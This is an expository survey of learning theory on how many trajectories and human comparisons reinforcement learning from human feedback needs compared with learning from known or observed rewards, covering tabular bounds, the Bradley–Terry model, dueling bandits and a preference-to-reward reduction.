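# How much data reinforcement learning from human feedback needs, compared with learning under known rewards

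## What is counted, and what learning costs when the reward is known

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system when nobody can write down a formula for good behaviour but people can recognise the better of two results. Researchers have applied it to robots, game playing and language models, where it helped turn text predictors into chat assistants. Usually, people first compare pairs of outputs and mark the one they prefer. Engineers then fit a reward model to these answers. The reward model is a function that gives every output a number, with higher numbers for outputs people tend to prefer. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the system's behaviour until its outputs score well under the reward model.

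Ordinary reinforcement learning starts at the last of these steps because the reward is given with the problem, such as the score of a game or the distance a robot has walked. RLHF has to learn the reward as well, so one would expect it to need more data. How much more depends on what counts as data and how much information about the reward the ordinary learner starts with.

### Trajectories, policies and two kinds of cost

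Theorists describe the learning problem as a Markov decision process. At each step the learner sees the current state (one of S possible states) and chooses an action (one of A), and the environment moves to a next state at random. The probabilities of these moves, called transitions, depend only on the current state, the action and possibly the step number. A complete run of H steps is called a trajectory, or episode, and H is the horizon. A reward function r gives each pair of state and action a number between 0 and 1, so the total reward of a trajectory, its return, lies between 0 and H.

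A policy π is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and its value J(π) is its average return. No finite amount of data can guarantee finding the best policy π\*, so the usual target is an ε-optimal policy, one with J(π) ≥ J(π\*) − ε. If H = 10 and ε = 0.1, the average return of such a policy falls short of the best by at most one per cent of the largest possible return. Such guarantees hold with probability at least 1 − δ, where the user picks the failure rate δ in advance.

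*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) distinguishes two measures of how much data RLHF needs. Sample complexity is the number of interactions with the environment, counted here in trajectories. Query complexity is the number of judgements that people have to make. Which kind of data is more expensive depends on the task. A simulated robot can run a million times overnight, while collecting a million human judgements means paying people to make them. With a real robot, the trajectories may well be more expensive. An algorithm can also need little of one kind of data and a lot of the other, so a single total would hide important differences between algorithms.

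### Four levels of information about the reward

"Learning with a reward" covers several situations that differ in what the learner receives.

| Level | What the learner receives |
|---|---|
| Known reward | The function r itself, so that it can compute the reward of any state and action without going there |
| Observed reward | A number, perhaps noisy, after each step it actually takes |
| Outcome label | One number for a whole trajectory, equal on average to the return |
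| Comparison | A person's answer to which of two trajectories, or two single actions, is better |

Each level in the table gives the learner less information than the one above it. A learner that has the reward function can compute the step rewards, adding up the step rewards gives an outcome label, and two noise-free outcome labels are enough to simulate a comparison. None of these conversions works in reverse. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) compared the lower three levels under the same objective and found that learning from outcome labels takes more data than learning from step rewards, even where the transitions are trivial.

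Theorists who ask whether RLHF is harder than "standard" reinforcement learning mostly measure learning from comparisons against learning from observed rewards, and seldom against learning with a known reward function. Wang and colleagues, for example, find that for many preference models, learning from comparisons requires little or no extra data, but their baseline is an algorithm that receives a reward number for the states and actions it visits. Ren and Xie also measure against observed step rewards. Using a known reward as the baseline instead would hardly change the answer in one standard class of problems, but would change it completely in text generation.

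### The benchmark for small finite problems

The standard class is the tabular one, in which S and A are small enough for the learner to keep separate statistics for every state and action. Here theorists know the cost of learning up to logarithmic factors. It is about

H³SA/ε² trajectories.

*Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proves that this many trajectories suffice for every ε up to H. It bounds the regret, the total shortfall against the best policy over K trajectories, by roughly √(SAH³K). If the learner then picks at random one of the policies it used, the average shortfall is at most about √(SAH³/K), which falls to ε once K reaches H³SA/ε². The guarantee is for a learner that only observes rewards, but it also covers one that knows the reward function, because that learner can generate the same observations.

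With S = 20, A = 5, H = 10 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives ten million trajectories. Halving ε multiplies that by four, and doubling the horizon multiplies it by eight. Earlier guarantees had the same leading term but added others that dominate when data are scarce. For UCBVI, the algorithm Azar, Osband and Munos (2017) introduced in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang and colleagues list an additional term of S²AH³/ε, which adds twenty million trajectories in this example.

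A short calculation shows where the cube of H comes from. Suppose the learner has tried each action in each state n times at each step. Its estimate of the average value of the next state is then off by at most about H/√n, since that value can be as large as H. Adding up H such errors gives H²/√n, and keeping this below ε would take H⁴SA/ε² trajectories. Azar and colleagues get a tighter bound because the variances of the next-state values, summed along a trajectory, cannot exceed the variance of the whole return, which is at most H². The value of the next state therefore cannot be highly uncertain at every step, and the errors add up to only about H^1.5/√n. Keeping this below ε takes n = H³/ε². Each trajectory supplies one visit per step, and these visits must be spread over SA state-action pairs, so the number of trajectories is SA times n, or H³SA/ε².

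If the transitions are the same at every step, the learner can pool its visits across the H steps, and the amount of data needed drops to H²SA/ε². Papers present the rates with and without this assumption as "the" rate for a known or pre-specified reward, so a factor of H between two papers may reflect only this difference or a different scaling of the rewards.

### Why knowing the reward saves so little there

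A learner that knows the reward function needs as many trajectories as one that has to discover the rewards, and the lower bound explains why. In *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020) used a family of deliberately difficult problems to prove that no algorithm can do better than order H³SA/ε².

In each of these problems, the learner begins in a waiting state and chooses when to leave it. It then moves down a branching tree to one of many leaves and takes an action there. The environment sends it to a good state or a bad state with equal probability, except that one secret combination of leaving time, leaf and action makes the good state slightly more likely. The good state gives a reward of 1 per step for the rest of the run, and the bad state gives none. There are at least HSA/12 combinations. Since about H steps of reward are at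 stake, raising the probability of the good state by order ε/H raises the value by order ε. Detecting a bias that small in a coin takes on the order of H²/ε² tosses. Each trajectory provides one toss for one combination, so the learner needs on the order of HSA × H²/ε² = H³SA/ε² trajectories.

Every problem in this construction has the same reward function, which is 1 in the good state from a fixed step onwards and 0 otherwise. The problems differ only in their transitions, and the histories from which Darwiche Domingues and colleagues derive the bound contain states and actions but no rewards. The proof would therefore still hold if the learner were given the reward function at the start. This means the lower bound applies to known rewards, while the upper bound of Zhang and colleagues applies to observed rewards, and the two agree up to logarithmic factors. In the worst tabular case, being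 told the reward function instead of observing rewards reduces the data needed by at most logarithmic factors.

The upper and lower bounds agree only as rates. The constant in the lower bound is 1/3,456, so in the example with ten million trajectories the proven minimum is only in the thousands, while the upper bound contains the fifth power of a logarithm. The formula is therefore useful for comparing settings but a poor guide to how many trajectories to collect.

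The same conclusion follows from the simulation lemma, which Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026) state in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*. If a learner evaluates a policy in an estimated model, its error is the sum of two parts, each added up along the trajectory: the error in the transition probabilities multiplied by the estimated value of what comes next, and the error in the immediate reward. Future value can be as large as H, whereas the immediate reward is at most 1. With n visits per state, action and step, reward errors add up to at most about H/√n, so n = H²/ε² visits are enough to estimate the rewards, a factor of H fewer than the transitions need. A learner with enough data to estimate the transitions therefore has more than enough to estimate the rewards.

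Agarwal, Kakade and Yang (2019), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, do this calculation for a related setting, in which runs never end, the learner can sample any state and action at will, and rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) corresponds to the horizon. Learning the transitions takes about SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples. Learning the rewards takes another SA/((1 − γ)²ε²) if they are noisy, but only SA if they are not, one for each state-action pair. With γ = 0.99, learning noisy rewards increases the total by about one per cent, ignoring constants and logarithms.

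This is why much of the theory treats a known reward as a harmless simplification. Azar and colleagues assume one and remark that unknown random rewards pose "no real difficulty". Belomestny and colleagues make the same remark, and *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) adopts the assumption to simplify notation. Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020) explain why in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*. To prepare for any reward, a learner must visit every important state and action many times anyway, and those visits are enough to learn the reward. All of these remarks assume that the learner observes a numerical reward on each visit. They do not carry over to a learner that gets only comparisons, because a visit then gives no information about the reward until somebody makes a judgement.

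### When the transitions are known

The data requirement is very different if the learner already knows its environment and lacks only the reward. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a work on finding the best policy within a given class, gives a lower bound for this case. The environment is deterministic, and the learner may know it completely. The instances differ only in the rewards at a single layer of states, and each policy collects the reward of the one state and action it reaches there. The problem is then a multi-armed bandit, in which the learner finds the best of K options by trying them out, and it takes at least order (K/ε²)·log(1/δ) trials. With 100 options and ε = 0.1, that is on the order of 10,000·log(1/δ) trials. A learner that knew the reward function would need none, because it could look up the largest of the 100 rewards.

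In single-turn text generation, a language model receives a prompt and writes one answer. The state is the prompt together with the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). The next state is always the old text with that token appended, so the transitions are fully known. If the true reward function were also known, dynamic programming could find the best policy by working out the best last token for every possible text, then the best token before that, and so on back to the prompt.

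This computation is infeasible because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows around 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens. In practice, engineers let the model write many answers, score them with the known function and adjust the model gradually. This takes computing time but brings in no information from outside.

For single-turn text, learning with a known reward needs zero trajectories from the world and zero human judgements, so a ratio between RLHF's data needs and this benchmark is meaningless. Every human comparison is additional data, and it makes sense to report the number of comparisons instead. The benchmark changes when the model holds a conversation or operates software, because a user's reply or a program's response is a transition that the model cannot compute in advance.

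### From an error in the reward to a loss in the policy

A learned reward is never exact. How exact it has to be follows from a short argument. Write Ĵ(π) for the value of a policy under the estimated reward, let π̂ be the policy that maximises Ĵ, and suppose that Ĵ(π) is within ε/2 of the true J(π) for every policy. Then

J(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂) − ε/2 ≥ Ĵ(π\*) − ε/2
≥ J(π\*) − ε,

so π̂ is ε-optimal. The middle inequality holds because π̂ is the best policy under the estimate, and the outer two use the assumed accuracy.

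By the simulation lemma, if the transitions are known or shared, knowing the reward of each step to within ε/(2H) is enough. With H = 10 and ε = 0.1, that means an error of at most 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the learner must also estimate the transitions, the total allowed error must be split between the rewards and the transitions.

The accuracy assumption covers every policy, although the argument applies it only to π\* and π̂, because nobody knows beforehand which policy π̂ will be. The optimiser seeks out policies that the estimate rates highly, including those it rates too highly by mistake, so a reward model that is accurate on average over the data may still be wrong about the policy the optimiser chooses. Comparisons can never reveal an error that shifts the value of all policies by the same amount, but such an error does no harm because it cancels in the difference between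 the values of π̂ and π\*.

### From comparisons to a reward

To get from people's choices to reward numbers one needs an assumption about how the two are connected. Most of the theory uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the probability that a person prefers item x to item y a function of the difference in their rewards:

P(x preferred to y) = σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

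Here σ is the logistic function. Two items with equal rewards each have a 50 per cent chance of being preferred, and if their rewards differ by 1, the item with the higher reward has a 73 per cent chance. The items may be single actions, written answers or entire trajectories.

Maximum likelihood fitting chooses, from the reward functions under consideration, the one that makes the recorded answers most probable. This is the function that maximises the sum, over all comparisons, of log σ(r(preferred item) − r(other item)). Suppose there are only two items, x and y. If people choose x in 73 comparisons out of 100, the best estimate of the reward difference is log(73/27), or about 0.99. If they choose x all 100 times, the likelihood keeps rising as the estimated difference grows, so no finite estimate maximises it. Theorists therefore assume a limit on the reward range R, the largest possible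 difference in reward between two compared items.

Disagreement among answers is useful. Wang and colleagues show that if people always pick the item with the higher reward, the best policy can be impossible to identify, because their answers show only the order of the items. Suppose the order is x, y, z, and the learner must choose between a certain y and an even gamble on x or z. The right choice depends on whether y's reward is closer to that of x or z, which the learner cannot work out from any number of error-free comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the learner can infer this from how often people pick the item with the lower reward. The learner must also know the curve that links reward differences to choices. Wang and colleagues show that without it, the best policy can remain undetermined even when there are only two candidate curves.

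How much a comparison tells about the size of a difference depends on the steepness of the curve. Differentiating σ gives

σ′(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) = 1/(2 + exp(z) + exp(−z)).

The curve is steepest at z = 0, where the slope is 1/4, and flattens on both sides. Over all differences from −R to R the smallest slope, α, is therefore the one at the ends, and

1/α = 2 + exp(R) + exp(−R).

| Reward range R | Chance that the better item wins at difference R | Rise in that chance if the difference grows by 0.1 | 1/α |
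|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 1.9 percentage points | 5.1 |
| 5 | 99.33% | 0.063 percentage points | 150 |
| 10 | 99.9955% | 0.00043 percentage points | 22,000 |

Upper bounds on the number of comparisons often contain 1/α or its square, which can outweigh everything else in the bound. This quantity describes the least informative pair that could occur, and most pairs in a given dataset may be much closer in reward than R. But if each step earns up to 1 and people compare whole trajectories, R can be as high as H, so a task of only ten steps may already fall in the last row.

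## Choosing between single options by comparison instead of by score

The extra data needed to learn from comparisons instead of scores is easiest to isolate in a single decision with no later consequences, such as which of K ranking methods a search engine should use. Such a decision has no transitions to learn, so any difference between scores and comparisons must come from the feedback itself. Each round uses one judgement, so the number of rounds equals the number of judgements.

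### Two bandit problems and their regret

In a multi-armed bandit, the learner picks one option per round and sees a noisy score. The average score of option x is its utility μ(x), a number between 0 and 1. An option's gap Δ is the highest utility of any option minus its own. The regret after T rounds is the sum of the gaps of the options picked.

In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two options per round and sees only which one wins. Yue, Broder and colleagues introduced the problem in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, with search engines in mind. A search engine can mix the results of two ranking methods in one list and record which method's results get more clicks. Users see both sets of results, so the regret of a round is the average of the two options' gaps from the best option. Regret is zero only if the learner compares the best option with itself, which gives it no information.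 With scores, picking the best option still improves the estimate of its utility.

The average of n scores is off by about 1/√n, so ruling out an option with gap Δ takes about log T/Δ² tries. Each try adds Δ to the regret, so each option adds about log T/Δ. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that UCB, which always picks the option with the highest plausible utility, has regret of order log T · Σ 1/Δ, summed over all options but the best. Whatever the gaps, its regret is also at most of order √(KT), up to logarithms. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives lower bounds of the same order for both.

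### Turning comparisons into scores

*A Theoretical Framework for Partially Observed Reward-States in RLHF* (2024) proves that regret grows in proportion to T if a learner takes the shortcut of treating every pair as one option and scoring it by whether the first member beats the second. The highest-scoring pair is the best option against the worst, so a good score-based learner will settle on that pair.

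Ailon, Karnin and Joachims (2014), in *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits*, avoid the trap by letting the score-based learner choose only one side of the duel. They assume a linear preference curve, on which y beats x with probability (1 + μ(y) − μ(x))/2. Their algorithm MultiSBM works as follows:

1. Set up K copies of a score-based algorithm such as UCB, one for each option.
2. Put on the left the option x that stood on the right in the previous round.
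3. Let the copy belonging to x choose the option y on the right.
4. Ask for a comparison, give that copy a score of 1 if y wins and 0 if x wins, and return to step 2.

The left-hand option x is fixed for each copy, so the average score for y is (1 + μ(y) − μ(x))/2. Each copy is therefore solving an ordinary bandit problem with the same best option as the original and every gap halved.

Running K copies might seem to multiply the regret by K. But a poor option appears on the right only about log T times, and therefore on the left only about log T times. Its copy runs for so few rounds that it adds regret of order log log T, while the copy belonging to the best option handles nearly all the rest. With H = Σ 1/Δ, and provided log T exceeds the cube root of K, the total regret is of order

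H log T + H·(K log K + K log log T + Σ log(1/Δ)).

The first term is the ordinary bandit rate, but its constant is about four times larger than for UCB with scores, because halving a gap quadruples the tries needed to rule out an option. *Dueling Bandits* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2020) later cut the constant by almost half with a variant of MultiSBM.

The guarantee is only a long-run one. With ten options, and ignoring constants, the terms in the number of options, K, outweigh log T until the number of rounds, T, reaches about 10²⁸. This may reflect the proof more than the algorithm, since Ailon and colleagues found that MultiSBM did better than earlier specialised methods in a wide variety of cases in simulations with six options and up to 32,000 rounds.

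Running K copies of the algorithm is impractical when the set of options is huge or infinite. For that case they propose Doubler, which uses one copy and divides time into blocks, each twice as long as the one before. Within a block, the left-hand option is drawn at random from the right-hand options of the previous block, so the copy's choices are again compared with options from a fixed distribution. Doubler's regret has an extra factor of log T if the underlying algorithm's regret is logarithmic in T, but only a constant factor if it grows like a power of T.

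A reduction in the opposite direction gives the lower bound. To solve an ordinary bandit with a dueling algorithm, the learner can try both options the algorithm suggests, see their scores and pick a winner at random with the probability given by the linear curve. This at most doubles the regret, so no dueling algorithm can beat the ordinary lower bounds by more than a factor of two.

A third method, Sparring, did best in the simulations, but Ailon and colleagues could prove nothing about it. It runs only two copies of a bandit algorithm, one for each side of the comparison, and gives the winner 1 and the loser 0. Sparring is hard to analyze because each copy faces an opponent that keeps learning, so its scores do not come from a fixed distribution. Saha and Gaillard (2022), in *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, solved this by using a bandit algorithm that also works when an adversary chooses the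 scores. They show that the expected dueling regret equals the average of the two copies' regrets, which gives a bound of about 4 log T · Σ 1/Δ, and at most 4√(KT) + 1 in the worst case.

Their proof works without utilities as long as there is a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other with probability above 1/2. The gap Δ is then the amount by which the winner's chance of beating another option exceeds 1/2.

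### The rates side by side

Yue and colleagues had already matched the ordinary rate under stronger assumptions. They assume that the options have a complete order. If a ranks above b and b above c, they also assume that a beats c by at least the larger of the margins between a and b and between b and c (strong transitivity), and by no more than the sum of the two. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies both conditions. Their algorithm, Interleaved Filter, compares a current favourite with each remaining option in turn, discards options that clearly lose, and replaces the favourite with any option that clearly beats it.

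| Feedback and assumption | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | log T · Σ 1/Δ | same order |
| Comparisons, utilities and a linear curve (MultiSBM) | log T · Σ 1/Δ, for very large T | same order |
| Comparisons, complete order with regular margins (Interleaved Filter) | K log T/Δ_min | same order when all margins are equal |
| Comparisons, Condorcet winner only (Saha and Gaillard) | log T · Σ 1/Δ | same order |

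Here Δ_min is the smallest gap. In every row, regret grows linearly with the number of options K, logarithmically with time T and inversely with the gap. Regret can grow linearly in K, even though there are K(K − 1)/2 pairs, because a learner can rule out an option by finding only one other that reliably beats it. If the learner tested every pair log T times, regret would grow with K².

Komiyama, Honda and colleagues (2015), in *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem*, derived the exact minimum long-run regret and gave an algorithm that attains it. If an opponent beats option i with probability p, ruling out i takes log T/d duels with that opponent, where d = p log(2p) + (1 − p) log(2(1 − p)) measures how far the duel is from a fair coin toss. The minimum is the same whether the learner may assume a complete order or only a Condorcet winner, so knowing that an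 order exists does not reduce long-run regret.

Suppose there are ten options with scores of 0 or 1, where the best averages 0.55 and the other nine average 0.45, and T is a million. With scores, the long-run formula gives about 690 tries for each poor option and a total regret of about 620. With comparisons on the linear curve, the best option wins 55 per cent of its duels, and each poor option needs about 2,760 duels. Each duel between a poor option and the best adds only half the gap in their averages to the regret, so the total is about 1,240. Comparisons therefore need four times as many judgements and cause twice the regret, however long learning goes on.

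Minimising regret and minimising the number of comparisons can require different algorithms. Yue and colleagues describe an older knockout tournament that finds the best of K options with probability 1 − δ using on the order of K log(1/δ)/m² comparisons, where m is the smallest margin. That rate is excellent if only the number of comparisons matters, but the tournament may use most of them to separate two bad options that are nearly equal. A search engine would be showing users bad results during those comparisons.

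### How many comparisons replace a rating

Suppose two options differ in reward by z, and the learner must estimate z with a standard error of 0.1. Let each rating equal the true reward plus noise of variance 1, the noise Chen and colleagues assume for bandit scores. The average of n ratings of one option has variance 1/n, so the difference between the two options' averages has variance 2/n. A standard error of 0.1 corresponds to a variance of 0.01, so the learner needs n = 200 ratings of each option, or 400 in all, whatever the value of z.

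Now let people compare the two options under the Bradley–Terry model, in which the first wins with probability p = σ(z). After n comparisons its observed share of wins has variance p(1 − p)/n. To get back to a reward difference, the learner computes log(share/(1 − share)), which magnifies small errors in the share by 1/(p(1 − p)). The estimate of z therefore has variance of about 1/(n·p(1 − p)), and a standard error of 0.1 takes

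n = 100/(p(1 − p)) = 100·(2 + exp(z) + exp(−z)) comparisons.

| True difference z | Comparisons needed | Ratings needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 400 |
| 1 | 509 | 400 |
| 3 | 2,214 | 400 |
| 5 | 15,042 | 400 |

At a difference of 5, the weaker option wins about one comparison in 150. Nearly all the information about z comes from how often these upsets happen, and estimating their frequency to within ten per cent takes about 100 upsets.

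The tie at 400 depends on the noise in the ratings. If its variance were 1/4, 100 ratings would be enough. A comparison also requires a person to look at two options. Ratings can also be reused, so if the learner already has a very precise estimate of the leading option's reward, it needs only 100 ratings of a challenger, instead of 400 comparisons between the two. This explains the fourfold difference in the ten-option example, where a bandit learner picks the best option so often that its estimate of that option's reward is almost exact.

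Estimating the size of a large difference takes far more comparisons than detecting which option is better. At z = 5, the better option wins five comparisons in a row 97 per cent of the time, whereas an equally good option would do so only 3 per cent of the time. A learner that only has to pick the best single option can stop after those five comparisons. It needs the 15,000 comparisons only if the size of the difference matters, for instance when it must weigh a safe outcome against a gamble.

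### What the equal rates assume

The reduction to scores assumes that a utility underlies people's choices, and it also relies on the linear curve. Suppose that option A always yields a reward of 5, while B yields 10 with probability 0.4 and 2 otherwise, an average of 5.2. If people compare one outcome of each and choose by the logistic curve, A wins 57 per cent of the time even though its average is lower. This cannot happen with a linear curve, because the chance of winning then depends only on the average utilities. To extend MultiSBM to other curves, Ailon and colleagues therefore assume that each option's utility is fixed. They also require the best option's margin over y to be at most a constant multiple of its margin over x plus x's margin over y. That constant does not affect the log T term.

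If utilities are fixed, the learner can find the best option without knowing the curve, because any curve that rises with the difference in utility gives the same order. Wang and colleagues showed that an unknown curve can leave the best policy undetermined, but this problem does not arise here.

Yue and colleagues' assumption of regular margins is also open to doubt. Komiyama and colleagues reproduce click data on six ranking methods for a search engine of scientific papers. The best method beat the fourth in 54 per cent of comparisons, while the second-best beat the fourth in 55 per cent, which violates strong transitivity. The violation is tiny, smaller than the difference between the two original estimates for the second-best and fourth methods. Still, the best method beat its rivals only 54 to 61 per cent of the time, so even small irregularities are large relative to the margins.

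### When there is only a Condorcet winner

Without utilities, the options below the winner may beat each other in a cycle. In an example constructed by Komiyama and colleagues, option 1 beats each of the others 60 per cent of the time, while 2 beats 3, 3 beats 4 and 4 beats 2, each 90 per cent of the time. Ruling out option 2 takes about 50 log T comparisons with option 1, but fewer than 3 log T with option 4. Each comparison with option 4 adds twice as much regret, but the total regret is still about nine times lower.

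The learner has to find such opponents first. Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026), in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, determined how many duels it takes to name the winner with a given confidence. If the winner is every other option's toughest opponent, as strong transitivity implies, the number is of order log(1/δ) · Σ 1/Δ², as it would be with scores. In general, for many options and a fixed confidence, it is of the order of the smaller of two sums, up to logarithms:

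Σ 1/Δ² and Σ K/L.

Here L is the sum of an option's squared losing margins against all opponents that beat it. Suppose there are 100 options, the winner beats each of the others by only 0.01, and each of the others also loses to one further opponent by 0.4. Comparing each of the others only with the winner would take on the order of 990,000 comparisons. Searching for the opponents that win by 0.4 reduces this to about 62,000. If those opponents were known in advance, checking them would take only about 600 comparisons, so nearly all of the 62,000 go into the search.

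*Copeland Dueling Bandits* (2015) points out that some problems have no Condorcet winner. The learner then needs another definition of "best". One candidate is the Borda winner, the option with the highest average chance of beating the others. *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem* (2013) warns against confusing the two. If A beats both B and C 51 per cent of the time and B beats C 90 per cent of the time, A is the Condorcet winner, but B is the Borda winner, with an average of 69.5 per cent against A's 51. Under the Bradley–Terry model the two definitions always agree, because the option with the highest reward meets both.

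## Turning comparisons into rewards inside an ordinary learning algorithm

MultiSBM lets a score-based bandit algorithm learn from comparisons without changing the algorithm. The same idea is attractive for problems with many steps, because researchers already have good algorithms for learning from observed rewards. Wang and colleagues place a Preference-to-Reward interface between such an algorithm and the people who make the comparisons. The algorithm runs trajectories as usual, and the interface supplies an estimate whenever the algorithm needs a reward. The interface requests new comparisons only if earlier ones leave that reward uncertain.

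### How the interface produces a reward

The interface starts with a class of candidate reward functions, and the theory assumes that the true one is among them. In a tabular problem the class can contain every way of assigning a number between 0 and 1 to each state-action pair. In a larger problem it might contain all weighted sums of d known features. The interface also runs a random policy once and keeps the resulting trajectory, τ₀, as a permanent reference. When the learning algorithm needs the reward of a trajectory τ, the interface goes through these steps:

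1. If τ already has a stored label, return it.
2. Otherwise, compute r(τ) − r(τ₀) for every reward function r that is still plausible. If all the results lie within 2ε₀ of each other, store one of them as the label and return it.
3. If they do not, ask people m times whether τ or τ₀ is better. The label is the reward difference x for which σ(x) comes closest to the share of comparisons that τ won.
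4. Store this label, and drop every reward function whose squared errors on the human-based labels add up to more than ε₀²/4. Return the label.

Suppose τ wins 620 of 1,000 comparisons. Since σ(0.49) = 0.62, its label is 0.49. A later trajectory that resembles τ may get its label in step 2, without new comparisons.

Each label is a reward measured relative to τ₀, which does no harm because this constant shift cancels when the learner compares policies. Fixing one side of the comparison also avoids a problem that *A Theoretical Framework for Partially Observed Reward-States in RLHF* describes, where a learner that controls both sides settles on a good policy paired with a bad one. The conversion in step 3 is still necessary because an algorithm that maximised its win rate against τ₀ could end up with a policy that wins often but has a lower average reward.

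People compare only trajectories that actually occurred. Artificial trajectories might reveal more about the reward, but Wang and colleagues rule them out because people may be unable to judge something like a screen of random pixels.

The interface can also compare single state-action pairs, which gives the learning algorithm a label after every step. If it compares whole trajectories instead, the algorithm must be able to learn from one number per run.

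### How much error the learning algorithm tolerates

The labels are never exact, so the guarantee depends on how well the underlying algorithm tolerates small reward errors. Wang and colleagues call an algorithm g(ε)-robust if it still finds an ε-optimal policy, with the same number of trajectories, when every reward is off by up to g(ε). This must hold even for the most harmful pattern of errors.

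In the tabular case, every algorithm tolerates a reward error of ε/(4H) per step. With errors this small, a policy within ε/2 of the best under the distorted rewards loses at most another ε/2 under the true rewards, by the earlier argument about errors in a learned reward. Aiming for ε/2 instead of ε takes four times as many trajectories, a constant factor that doesn't change the rates.

Algorithms for large state spaces may tolerate less error in the rewards. One of them, GOLF, tolerates error of order ε/(H√b), where b measures how complex the learning problem is.

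Wang and colleagues also give a way to make any algorithm tolerate some error in the rewards. It replaces each reward with either 2H or −2H, chosen at random so that the average is correct. A small error in the reward then changes the probability of each value only slightly. If the algorithm uses C labels, each off by at most 1/C, the probability of any particular sequence of labels changes by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7, so the algorithm's failure rate rises by at most the same factor.

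The recipe is simple, but its tolerance g is only 1/C, and the number of comparisons grows with 1/g². For an algorithm that uses C = 40,000 labels, 1/g² is 1.6 billion. Wang and colleagues' claim that the number of comparisons does not scale with the number of trajectories holds only for algorithms with a larger tolerance than the recipe provides.

### How often plausible rewards can disagree

The interface requests comparisons only when plausible reward functions disagree about a new trajectory. The eluder dimension limits how often that can happen. Consider a sequence of items where, for each new item, two functions in the class nearly agree on all the earlier items (their squared differences add up to at most ε²) but differ by at least ε on the new one. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest such sequence, at scale ε or any larger scale. Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in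 *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, describe it informally as the longest sequence of adversarially chosen points a learner must see before it can predict the value everywhere else.

| Class of reward functions | Eluder dimension |
|---|---|
| A separate number for each of SA state-action pairs | At most SA |
| Weighted sums of d features | About d, up to a logarithm |
| 0 below an unknown cut-off and 1 above it, on n ordered items | n |
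| A single ReLU neuron with d inputs | Can be exponential in d |

The cut-off class shows why the order of the items matters. Suppose there are 1,000 items, all with true reward 0. If they arrive in ascending order, each 0 leaves open the possibility that the next item is a 1, so the learner may need 1,000 labels. A learner that could choose the items would start in the middle and need only about ten labels. The interface cannot choose the items, because the learning algorithm determines which trajectories to run, so the theory has to allow for the worst order.

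A ReLU neuron outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and 0 otherwise. Neural networks are often built from these neurons, so the last row is a problem for the kind of reward model that engineers use in practice. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* points out that the eluder dimension can be too pessimistic, and that a different algorithm does better on this class. Still, the guarantee for the interface may be of little use for large neural networks.

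Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so the relevant class also includes every candidate function shifted by a constant. For weighted sums, this adds one parameter. For other classes, the best bound in Wang and colleagues' paper is of order H·d^1.5/ε, which would considerably increase the number of comparisons. In what follows, d is the eluder dimension of the shifted class.

### The guarantee and its proof

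Suppose the underlying algorithm needs C trajectories when it observes rewards, and tolerates an error of g. Theorem 4 of Wang and colleagues shows that with the interface it finds an ε-optimal policy with the same C trajectories and, up to logarithms, about

d²/(α²g²) comparisons.

The theorem assumes that the preference curve is known and that its slope is at least α over the possible reward differences. The proof sets ε₀ to g/2 and m to about d/(α²ε₀²), then proceeds in four parts.

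*The labels based on comparisons are accurate.* The share of wins in m comparisons is typically within about 1/√m of the true probability. Since the slope is at least α, the error in the reward difference is at most about 1/(α√m). With a large enough constant in m, this is at most ε₀/(4√d).

The true reward function stays in the plausible set because its squared errors on d such labels add up to at most d · ε₀²/(16d) = ε₀²/16, which is below the limit of ε₀²/4.

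*Requests for comparisons are rare.* At each request, two plausible functions differ by at least 2ε₀ on the new trajectory, so at least one of them differs from the truth by at least ε₀. That function nearly matches the truth on all trajectories that people judged earlier, because it is still in the plausible set. Each request therefore extends a sequence of the kind that defines the eluder dimension, so there can be at most d requests.

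*The remaining labels are accurate enough.* If the interface makes no request, all plausible functions agree to within 2ε₀ = g. The true function is one of them, so the label is within g of the truth, which the learning algorithm can tolerate.

The total is dm comparisons, from d requests of m comparisons each. Training pauses for human answers at most d times, whereas an algorithm that requested comparisons after every run would have to wait each time. The learner could instead learn the whole reward function before training starts, but without a good existing dataset it would have to explore the environment before knowing which parts matter.

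### Forty thousand trajectories and four million comparisons

Wang and colleagues apply the theorem to UCBVI, the tabular algorithm of Azar and colleagues, with comparisons of single state-action pairs. Here d is about SA and g is about ε/H, which gives

H³SA/ε² trajectories and H²S²A²/(α²ε²) comparisons.

With S = 10, A = 4, H = 10 and ε = 1, the learner may fall short of the best policy by at most a tenth of the largest possible return. Single-step rewards differ by at most 1, so 1/α is 5.1 and 1/α² is about 26. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, the learner needs 1,000 × 40 = 40,000 trajectories and 100 × 1,600 × 26 ≈ 4 million comparisons.

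Wang and colleagues write that their method has no sample complexity overhead, meaning that an algorithm that observes rewards would also run 40,000 trajectories. That algorithm would get its rewards from the environment, whereas the interface requires people to make about 100 comparisons per trajectory. At ten seconds each, the comparisons would take over 11,000 hours.

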